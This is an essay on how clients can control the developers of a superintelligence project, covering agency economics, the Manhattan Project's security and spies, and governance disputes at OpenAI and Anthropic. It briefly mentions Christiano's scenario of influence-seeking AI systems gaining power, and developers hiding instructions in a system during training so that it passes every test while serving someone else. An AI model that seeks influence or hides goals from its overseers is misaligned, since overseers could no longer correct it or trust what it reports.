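*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, an agent investigates several projects and recommends one. The principal can always overrule him, but she does so only when she has learned enough to prefer another project. Some projects are so bad that an uninformed principal would do worse by choosing blindly than by accepting the agent's recommendation, so she approves whatever he proposes.

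If a client has the final say but only a 20 per cent chance of understanding the options for itself, and the developer has a 90 per cent chance, the client makes the actual choice in 20 per cent of cases. The developer makes it when only the developer understands them, which is 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8 per cent, neither knows enough to go ahead. If the client's preferred project is worth 100 to the client and the developer's is worth 60 to the client on average, the client can expect 63.2 (0.2 × 100 + 0.72 × 60), before the cost of its own investigations.

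An agent gains more real authority when the principal has too many agents to supervise or when a decision is urgent. The same can happen when several principals share the benefits and each leaves the checking to the others. A superintelligence project with a dozen large investors and a close rival would probably have all of these difficulties. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside company directors who don't start asking questions until they receive the annual report, when they usually have to approve it.

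The client could try to learn more, but in the model, an agent who expects the principal to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. If their aims differ enough, he may also withhold information that would help her investigate, because he loses his say once she understands the options. So a client may learn less from a developer with different aims by keeping tight formal control than by leaving him alone, even though it most needs to hear from such a developer.

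Aghion and Tirole contrast this with older models of monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling. In those models, more checking reliably improves behaviour. The honesty condition above makes the same assumption, so it applies well to a technician who rewrites a system's goals at night, but poorly to an argument about whether a system is ready for more training.

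A footnote in the paper mentions one useful option for an uninformed principal. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the disastrous project. A client could likewise withhold permission for the next stage until the developer showed that the system lacked some dangerous ability. The client would need to be able to check the evidence, but this may take less expertise than finding it.

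Control over research also affects the wage scientists will accept. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) assumes that a scientist will work for some wage R if he can choose his own approach, but will want R + z if he knows he will have to follow one he dislikes. It cites Stern's evidence that biologists accepted less pay in return for freedom. If R is $100,000, z is $250,000 and there is a 40 per cent chance that he will have to follow an approach he dislikes, he will want $200,000.

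Whether control is worth the extra $100,000 depends on how close the project is to completion. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages of research all succeed. At the last stage, the extra salary pays for itself if directing the scientists raises the chance of success by one in 100,000. At the first stage, there might be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will all succeed. Success at the first stage is then worth about $10 million, so directing the scientists has to raise its chance by one in a hundred. Aghion and colleagues conclude that early research often belongs in universities, where scientists choose their own work, and late research in companies, which can direct them.

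The same reasoning suggests that a client can leave AI researchers alone at first but should insist on control near the end. But Aghion and colleagues keep z, which represents how much researchers mind taking orders, the same at every stage. A researcher a month away from the first superintelligence might mind an order to stop much more than he would have minded a change of topic five years earlier. They also assume a client that wants to finish and wants everyone to concentrate on the task, whereas the most valuable order for the client of a superintelligence project could be to wait.

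### How the three motives respond

A developer who wants money is the easiest to predict. He responds to penalties and bonds much as the honesty condition describes, with a rival's bribe as another G. If a rival offers him $50 million for a copy of the system, he sells it when the chance of detection is 50 per cent and refuses when it is 90 per cent. Of the three types of developer, he also responds most strongly to a badly designed bonus, and will neglect safety to earn it even if he means no harm. When the sums on offer are small enough for the penalties to work, he may be the best of the three to employ.

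A curious scientist is less interested in the bonus but cares a great deal about freedom and access to the system, which the client can also take away. If he would give up $2 million to keep working on the project, dismissal costs him $3 million instead of $1 million. With the same $9 million penalty and even odds of detection, he will turn down $12 million. But the extra deterrent disappears when the client orders him to stop, because he then loses the work even if he obeys. Suppose finishing one forbidden experiment is worth $2 million to him, and the client would notice it only one time in ten because the scientist is the person who understands what the computers are doing. The most he would forgo is then 0.1 × 10/0.9, or about $1.1 million, so he runs the experiment.

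When developers believe in a mission, the client's most promising approach is to find those who share the client's own mission. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak studied organisations such as public bureaucracies and private nonprofits, whose staff often believe in the organisation's purpose. They found that matching agents to principals with the same mission makes an organisation more efficient and reduces the need for strong financial incentives. If it takes $50,000 to get extra effort from an ordinary engineer, and a believer gets $30,000 worth of satisfaction from the same result, the client needs to pay the believer only $20,000. The believer may also do the safety work that nobody can measure. His G could even be negative, meaning he wouldn't take the system for himself even if nobody were watching.

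Besley and Ghatak add that matching can entrench conservatism and resistance to innovation. In a school, teachers who joined for one kind of teaching might resist another. In a superintelligence project, staff who joined to build one kind of system could refuse to build the one the client now wants. If a believer thinks the client is about to misuse the system, his G includes everything he thinks he would save by taking it, so the threat of fines or prison may not deter him. Monitoring can still stop him, for instance if any change to the system requires a second person's approval.

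A client that can't tell the money-seeker, the scientist and the believer apart has to use the same rules for all three, and rules that work for one can backfire with another. Heavy surveillance deters the money-seeker but raises the wage needed to hire the scientist. Freedom pleases the scientist but also gives a dissenting believer room to act. I read these models as suggesting that the client should pay mostly fixed wages and give people a good deal of freedom in their research. It should save its strictest checks for a short list of acts that everyone agrees are wrong, such as copying the system or single-handedly changing its goals, and make those checks before the system is finished. This doesn't settle how to control decisions where nobody outside the project knows the right answer.

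### Hanson and his critics

Economists have used models like these for decades without predicting disaster, as the economist Robin Hanson pointed out in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), his reply to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano feared that machine learning would make society very good at pursuing whatever it can easily measure, while people became less able to get what they really want, until humans lost any real influence over the future. He also feared that AI systems that seek influence for themselves would spread. Hanson read this as a claim that AI systems are agents whose principals end up far worse off as the agents get smarter.

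Hanson replied that the research on agency doesn't support this. "Agency rents" are the extra earnings an agent gets because others can't see everything he knows and does. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which in effect makes them infinitely smart, and still typically find that these rents are modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing someone to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with a more capable adviser. In his view, anyone who claims that AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

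Christiano answered that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems could accumulate until they had more influence than humans, even though humans were richer than before. This applies to human developers too. A company that earns more than it needs from its clients can spend the difference on lobbying or buying out its investors, and end up controlling the client without breaking a contract.

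Other critics objected that these models nearly always assume the principal is as rational as the agent, an assumption that superhuman AI would break. Hanson said that some models do pair a less rational principal with a perfectly rational agent, and that they don't show huge extra rents. This objection matters much less for human developers, who know more about the system than their clients do but aren't vastly more intelligent. Economists have studied such gaps in knowledge for decades.

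A further objection, which does apply to a superintelligence project, is that the standard models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. A client that doesn't know that a developer can hide an instruction in a system during training won't pay auditors to look for one or write a penalty for it into the contract. In the honesty condition, both p and L could then be close to zero.

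Critics also took up Hanson's example of the child ruler. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his protector, the future Richard III, took his throne and probably had him killed. The models leave out such cases because they assume that courts will enforce contracts. Hanson replied that a few examples are hardly evidence that smarter agents are worse on average. His objection is reasonable, since advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, and a fair test would compare how often child and adult rulers were deposed. But Richard benefited from having no court above him, and he didn't need to be smarter than an adult king to do so. For the client of a superintelligence project, the lack of such a court matters more than the adviser's intelligence.

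Hanson's list of what makes agency difficult is also less reassuring for this case than his conclusion. He says agency tends to be harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when the link between effort and outcome is noisy, when agents are more unique, and when they can coordinate easily. All of these seem to describe a small group of researchers at one of a few leading AI companies. He also says agency gets harder when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes, which is puzzling because a larger threat makes cheating less attractive in the honesty condition. He gives no reason for this claim, and may have meant the reverse.

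## How well did governments control the scientists who built the atomic bomb?

A government at war has powers over its developers that no ordinary client has. The best-documented case of a government using these powers on scientists is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help. In 1942 the client, the American government, turned the work over to the Army, which put General Leslie Groves, an engineer, in charge. The developers were scientists and engineers. Many feared a German bomb, others loved the physics, and a few wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb too.

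The project came to employ tens of thousands of people, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history. Its leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the 1945 fiscal year alone. Most of the staff worked at huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs. A much smaller group designed the weapons at Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed from 1943.

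### Compartments, fences and informers

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Each person was to know everything he needed for his own job and nothing else. Managers split up blueprints so that nobody could work out a plant's purpose from one set, and spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Officials gave workers at one plant a plausible but false account of what they were making. These measures limited how much a disloyal worker could give away, though they would not stop him from talking.

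Many scientists hated compartmentalization. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because people who each held half of an important answer were in different compartments. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that it was like working with "three hands tied behind your back". Groves thought compartments had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Szilard and Groves were both defending positions they had taken during the war, and there is no way to test who was right. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, was probably closest to the truth in September 1945, when he conceded that the officers had had to be strict but said they had wasted talent and lost precious time.

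Groves first planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. He gave way because so many of the people Oppenheimer wanted to recruit objected, but he reserved the right to militarize the laboratory later. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how the site still became an Army post. Military police guarded the gates of a 9½-foot fence around the technical area, and censors read private letters from December 1943. Residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944.

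Within Los Alamos, Oppenheimer won his staff more freedom to discuss their work. The scientists held a weekly colloquium on one another's research. Groves complained that they discussed too much of the project, Oppenheimer replied that the talks raised morale, and the two agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. The meetings presumably helped the designers, but they also let any spy among the scientists learn about much more than his own work.

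The Manhattan Project's counterintelligence agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and carried hidden recorders. They dealt with more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943, for example, several clergymen in the South preached about the energy in uranium-235, and agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The project's historians thought people kept the secret mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

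### Why Groves cleared Oppenheimer

Groves chose Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos in February 1943, knowing that he had given money to communist-supported causes and that his wife and brother had been communists. That June, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who was investigating suspected Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash said Groves could replace Oppenheimer or train a successor, but recommended that the generals warn him in person and assign him bodyguards who would also watch him. Pash expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honour he would gain if the bomb worked. The plan would also have worked on a disloyal man who cared enough about his career.

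Groves's security officers "could not and would not clear" Oppenheimer, Groves recalled in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, given at a 1954 hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his access to secrets. Groves read the original evidence himself because he thought the officers would miss the significance of much of it. In July 1943 he ordered them to clear Oppenheimer regardless of what they knew about him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". This got Groves the director he wanted, but it also meant he could hardly threaten to dismiss Oppenheimer.

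In 1954 Groves was asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer again, and he said no. He read the law then in force as excluding anyone who might be a danger, however useful, even if the chance was only 5 or 10 per cent. When he cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, he had been free to weigh the danger against Oppenheimer's usefulness, and he had wanted the bomb quickly. He could therefore have given both answers without changing his mind about Oppenheimer's loyalty.

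In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash that a friend had been acting as a go-between for the Soviets and people at the Berkeley laboratory, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. Oppenheimer admits in Polenberg's edition of the 1954 transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), that he "invented a cock-and-bull story". John Lansdale, Groves's security aide, testified that his men had opened Oppenheimer's mail and followed him whenever he left the project. Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who ruled on the case, found no indication that Oppenheimer had ever divulged a secret.

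Groves took a risk on Oppenheimer that turned out well, but it was one of several. After the war, Groves warned David Lilienthal, his civilian successor, that he had hired people whose loyalty he doubted, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts on his Nuclear Secrecy blog.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He had clearance to work on the British atomic project from 1941, according to the British government historians' *What's the Context?* (2020), and he later told MI5, Britain's security service, that he had spied for the Soviet Union since 1942. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with explosives. He also gave his courier sketches of the bomb, according to the laboratory's history page *Spies*.

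In *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, his confession of January 1950, Fuchs called this the worst thing he had done. He had passed secrets for about seven years, until early 1949. American codebreakers in the Venona programme had found one of his reports in intercepted Soviet messages. The authorities arrested him in February 1950, and a British court sentenced him to fourteen years. They might have had no case without his confession because, according to The National Archives' description of his file, MI5's investigation produced no evidence of his espionage.

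Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. According to The Nation, he took leave for his nineteenth birthday in the autumn of 1944, went to New York and found a Soviet agent. He passed on information about implosion and other parts of the bomb's design. When the FBI questioned him, he confessed to nothing. More than fifty years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he explained that he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb, but he still admitted no particular act of espionage.

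The Nation says Army codebreakers identified Hall in 1949, while OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office, says the FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s. The government never prosecuted him because it did not want to reveal in court that it had read the Soviet messages. The public learned his name in 1995.

Neither Fuchs nor Hall knew that the other was a spy. This helped the Soviet Union, which was also a client relying on agents it couldn't fully trust. It could compare the two men's drawings, and an agent who invented or altered something would have had trouble making it match what the other sent.

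Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts four spies who worked there during the war. Two of them were David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, and Oscar Seborer, an Army technician whose spying became public only in 2019. Since these two were already soldiers, putting the scientists in uniform probably would not have solved the problem. Counterintelligence agents caught none of the four during the war. If they had had an even chance of catching each spy independently, all four would have escaped only one time in sixteen. The real chance was therefore probably lower than even, and the count leaves out any spies nobody has identified.

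The agents did better at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, where they and the FBI discovered spies in 1943 and 1944. The spies lost their jobs, and the Army then drafted some of them into harmless posts and sent one to the Pacific. A likely reason is that the Berkeley spies worked through local Communist Party members, whereas Fuchs and Hall volunteered directly.

These successes misled the project's official historians, who wrote in 1944 that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) shows that they were mistaken. A client that judges its auditors by the spies they catch will overestimate them. This matters because the client has to guess the chance of detection when applying the honesty condition, the rule for when a developer gains nothing by cheating.

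Better pay would hardly have stopped Fuchs or Hall, since both believed they were doing good. Background checks did not help much either. Fuchs had been a communist for years, so a strict ban on communists might have kept him out, but it would probably have excluded Groves's laboratory director too.

### What the government got

The scientists designed and made the bombs in less than three years (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). They tested one in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the government chose when and where to use the next two. Investigators found no German espionage during the war and never established a case of enemy sabotage. When somebody drove nails through electric cables at the Tennessee site, the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

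Even Klaus Fuchs, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union, worked hard on it for the United States, and the design succeeded. The Manhattan Project had a serious problem with spies, but there is no known case of a scientist steering the bomb's development away from what the government wanted.

The answer is less clear if the client is the American people, as in Bostrom's chain from voters to scientists. Groves had firm control of the scientists, but most of the people who were supposed to control Groves didn't know what he was doing. Officials didn't brief any leader in Congress on the project until February 1944. By that summer they had told seven leading members, who helped pass its budget without telling the rest what it was for. When Congressman Albert Engel asked questions in February 1945, the Secretary of War and a colleague talked him out of objecting on the floor of the House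 and promised him a visit to some of the sites.

### After the German threat had gone

By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter a German bomb, so he asked to leave. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that Groves had already shocked him in March by saying over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was writing forty years later and admits that he may not have had Groves's exact words.

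When Rotblat asked to leave, the security chief produced a thick dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, and the chief conceded that it was worthless. The project's agents had built a case against a loyal man at the same laboratory where they missed the spies Fuchs and Hall. Rotblat still had to promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues couldn't learn from him that he was leaving on principle. He and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. No other scientist left on principle, according to Holdren's *Retrospective*.

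Rotblat had asked some of the others why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right, and wanted to put off any debate until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared harming their careers. He thought most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, testified in 1954 that he and his colleagues began to think about the moral implications only when the bomb fell on Japan.

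Dissent was more open in Chicago, where the scientists had finished most of their work. In June 1945, seven of them, under James Franck, wrote the Franck report. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race harder to prevent, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. That month, a panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

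Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the test, and has 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after he published the terms he would impose. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities first. They did not threaten to stop work, which would have been an empty threat by then.

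Szilard's petition went to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, then to Groves's deputy and on to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and neither the Secretary nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum. While the petition was circulating, Groves was looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask about the adviser's 1943 meeting with Szilard, hoping to learn that Szilard had revealed secrets, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*.

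The petition's signers were some of Truman's own developers, and they tried to reach him through the proper channels. Groves, who was as much the president's agent as they were, decided what Truman would hear from them. Even if Truman had read the petition, he might well have made the same decision about the bomb.

### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer gave the best-known account of what motivated scientists, but he was talking mainly about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than those used on Japan. In October 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test, he chaired a committee that advised against an all-out effort to build it. He told the 1954 hearing that the members objected because they disliked the weapon, not because they thought it impossible. Edward Teller and others later found a much better design. Oppenheimer said he couldn't imagine the committee taking the same tone if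 it had known in 1949 what it knew by early 1951. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", he said, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said the same had happened with the atomic bomb.

Oppenheimer's explanation fits what Rotblat's colleagues said about wanting to see the test. But he was defending himself against the charge that he had held up the hydrogen bomb, so it helped him to say he would have supported a better design. He also said he wasn't at all sure his colleagues would agree.

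During the war this curiosity helped the client, because it kept people at work after their original reason had gone. Groves never had to order them to stop, so the Manhattan Project provides almost no evidence about whether scientists would obey that order, which might be the one the client of a superintelligence project most needs to give.

### How far the comparison goes

Groves had advantages that a client of today's AI companies lacks. A physicist who wanted to build an atomic bomb in wartime America had only one project to join, while an AI researcher who dislikes a client's rules can often move to a rival company. Groves could also have a suspect drafted, and most of his staff wanted to win the war. A state-run AI project, which some people have proposed, might make the government the only client again, but it could not count on the same loyalty in peacetime.

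The bomb was also much harder to copy than software. Even with the design from Fuchs and Hall, the Soviet Union had to produce its own plutonium, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after the Americans. A spy who copied a finished AI system's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the system itself. The spy's new employer would still need powerful computers to run it, but buying or renting those would be far easier than building a plutonium plant.

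Groves could also check the bomb itself, and the test in New Mexico showed that it exploded as intended. A bomb has no goals for a disloyal designer to alter, whereas an AI system might pass every test its client could devise and still serve somebody else.

The Army also held the bombs once the scientists had built them. A scientist who wanted to keep one would have had to get it past the military police and find an aircraft and a crew, and even then he could not have defeated the United States with one bomb. Fuchs gained nothing close to a decisive strategic advantage by giving away a design, so a court could still imprison him eight years after he started spying. The developers of a superintelligence, by contrast, would be running the system before their client knew what it could do.

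## Who are the clients of today's AI companies, and what can they enforce?

General Groves answered to one government, which ordered the bomb and paid for it. No single client commissions the most advanced AI systems. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to build and then looked for funding. Donors, investors and customers have all paid, and both companies also say they work for humanity. Each of these groups has some claim to be the client, but none has all the powers Groves had.

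### What each client can demand

| Client | Information | Choosing and dismissing leaders | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors to a nonprofit | What the charity publishes, plus anything promised with the gift | No | Usually only over a gift with conditions |
| Investors | Company accounts, plus anything in their contracts | Through votes, if their shares carry any | Yes, if directors breach their duties |
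| A controlling foundation or trust | Reports from the directors it appoints | Directors directly, the chief executive through them | Rarely needed, since it can replace the directors |
| Customers | What their contracts promise | No | Yes, for breach of contract |
| The public | What the law makes companies disclose | No | Mostly through a state's attorney general |

Customers have the least formal power, but they can leave. At Anthropic this is a weak threat from any one of them. The five largest customers provided about 25 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and none provided more than 10 per cent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. A typical member of that group therefore accounts for about 5 per cent. The company's quarterly revenue had just grown by 45 per cent in three months, and at that pace it would replace such a customer in about two weeks.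 (A government is a different sort of customer, because it can also make laws.)

Humanity's legal position is weaker than the companies' mission statements suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, gives this purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

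But only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in October 2026, 2 per cent of Anthropic would have cost $30 billion, so its listing that November gave far more people the right to sue. They would still find it hard to win, because Delaware law protects a director's informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. As investors, they may also want the directors to give less weight to the public purpose.

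The legal form may do more to protect directors who want to be careful. An ordinary company's directors might fear a lawsuit if they gave up profits to delay a dangerous product. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The legal form allows directors to put safety first, but outsiders have almost no way to make them do it.

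### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders stated in its certificate of incorporation that it would not exist for anyone's private gain. By 2019 they wanted more money than donors would give, so they set up a "capped-profit" company underneath the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

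OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive without asking the investors. This is about as much formal power as a client could want. On 17 November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

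More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and heard of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was set to return as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

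In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority and the staff had real authority. Dismissing Altman was a weak penalty because he had another job within three days. Microsoft could hire both him and the staff because it already supplied OpenAI's computers and had rights to its technology. The board had nothing similar to offer the staff, and it explained its decision so vaguely that they had little reason to take its side.

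We can't tell from the letter why so many people signed. Some presumably admired Altman or thought the board had behaved badly. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review traced Altman's dismissal from OpenAI to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so it shouldn't be treated as a failed attempt to stop a dangerous system. But a board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it will also struggle to judge whether a system is safe. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later testified that Altman would tell one colleague something and then tell the next "completely the opposite".

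### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on good causes. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operated, had a say because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October.

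The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27 per cent, but a memorandum with California's attorney general established that only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The two states also obtained these conditions:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and disregard shareholders' profits. This is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets them weigh the two.
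- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI governs itself.

Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these protections are stronger than those proposed earlier, but she sees two weaknesses. Such a company doesn't have to publish much, so outsiders can hardly tell how well it is run. And many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

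Her second worry applies to the foundation itself. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in the spring of 2026, which made the foundation's 26 per cent stake worth about $220 billion. If halting a release reduced the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have spent on curing diseases. The directors wouldn't lose this money personally, but people who run a charity usually care about how much it can do. In September 2026 another outsider joined the foundation's board, Paul Christiano, whose scenario of creeping loss of control Robin Hanson criticised. He observes the company's board but has no vote on it.

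The committee also depends on hearing about a problem in time. An internal group at OpenAI assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Halting a release therefore means overruling Altman, and the last board that tried to overrule him fired him and had to reinstate him within a week. The new committee has a clearer legal basis and a narrower task, which should help. Staff are less likely to resign over a delayed release than over losing their leader.

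### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, less than a third of what the nonprofit had raised from donors. He left the board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company, alleging that they "stole a charity" by using his support for an altruistic project to enrich themselves. His two main claims were that they had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use gifts for their intended purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

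The lawsuit made the founders' private papers public. In notes to himself from 2017, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also worried about assuring Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, writing that if they turned it into a commercial company three months later, "it was a lie". In another note, he wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him". Musk's lawyers treated these notes as an admission that the founders had planned to get rich and knew they were deceiving a donor.

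OpenAI said that Musk had quoted the notes out of context. That year the founders and Musk were all discussing a commercial company, and Musk had asked to be majority owner and chief executive. On this reading, Brockman was considering whether to accept Musk's terms or push him out, and his writing that it would be wrong to steal the nonprofit suggests he had a conscience. Emails from the time support part of this account. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, objected to a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a nonprofit.

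Brockman's notes are better evidence of motive than any mission statement, because he didn't expect anyone else to read them. They show that he thought about money and that he had scruples, so Musk's lawyers and OpenAI's could each quote the parts that helped their case. They don't show which he would have put first if he had been forced to choose, and they record what he thought in 2017, eight years before the restructuring. A donor deciding whether to trust Brockman in 2017 could not have read the notes, and Musk needed a federal lawsuit to get them.

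The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the restructuring and award damages of more than $100 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. The Free Press Journal puts the damages at $150 billion. He asked for the money to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, not himself. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Musk could have wanted both to restore the charity and to cripple a rival, since winning would have done both.

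On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory because a judge decides such claims, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed his federal case in August 2024, so the charitable trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the breach before August 2021. He testified that he understood the full change only in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so closely involved in its early work should have understood much sooner.

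The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case, explains that the jurors first had to decide whether each claim was out of time. They answered yes, so under the verdict form's instructions they skipped the questions about whether anyone had broken a trust or enriched themselves unjustly. Musk called the outcome a technicality. OpenAI's lawyer said it confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", which goes well beyond what the jurors had to decide.

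Time limits on lawsuits start sooner for better-informed clients, which is awkward when a developer drifts gradually from its original purpose. OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in 2019, deepened its partnership with Microsoft over the next four years and restructured again in 2025. A donor who sues after the first step has little evidence of betrayal and may look paranoid. If he waits until the evidence is strong, the developer can say that the first step should have warned him.

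Even if Musk had won, he might not have got what he wanted. Before the trial, he asked for an order to stop the restructuring, and the judge called such an order "extraordinary and rarely granted". Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that she was deeply hesitant to undo what the two attorneys general had negotiated.

Musk immediately said he would appeal. But American courts usually allow an appeal only when the whole case is over, and his competition claims were still waiting for a second phase. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims. As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator, so the parties could settle everything before a higher court reviews the case. It therefore remains unclear whether a donor who sues in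 time can hold an AI company to its founding purpose.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 the company created a trust to represent its mission. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who choose and remove some of its directors. The trust could at first choose one of five directors. This was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

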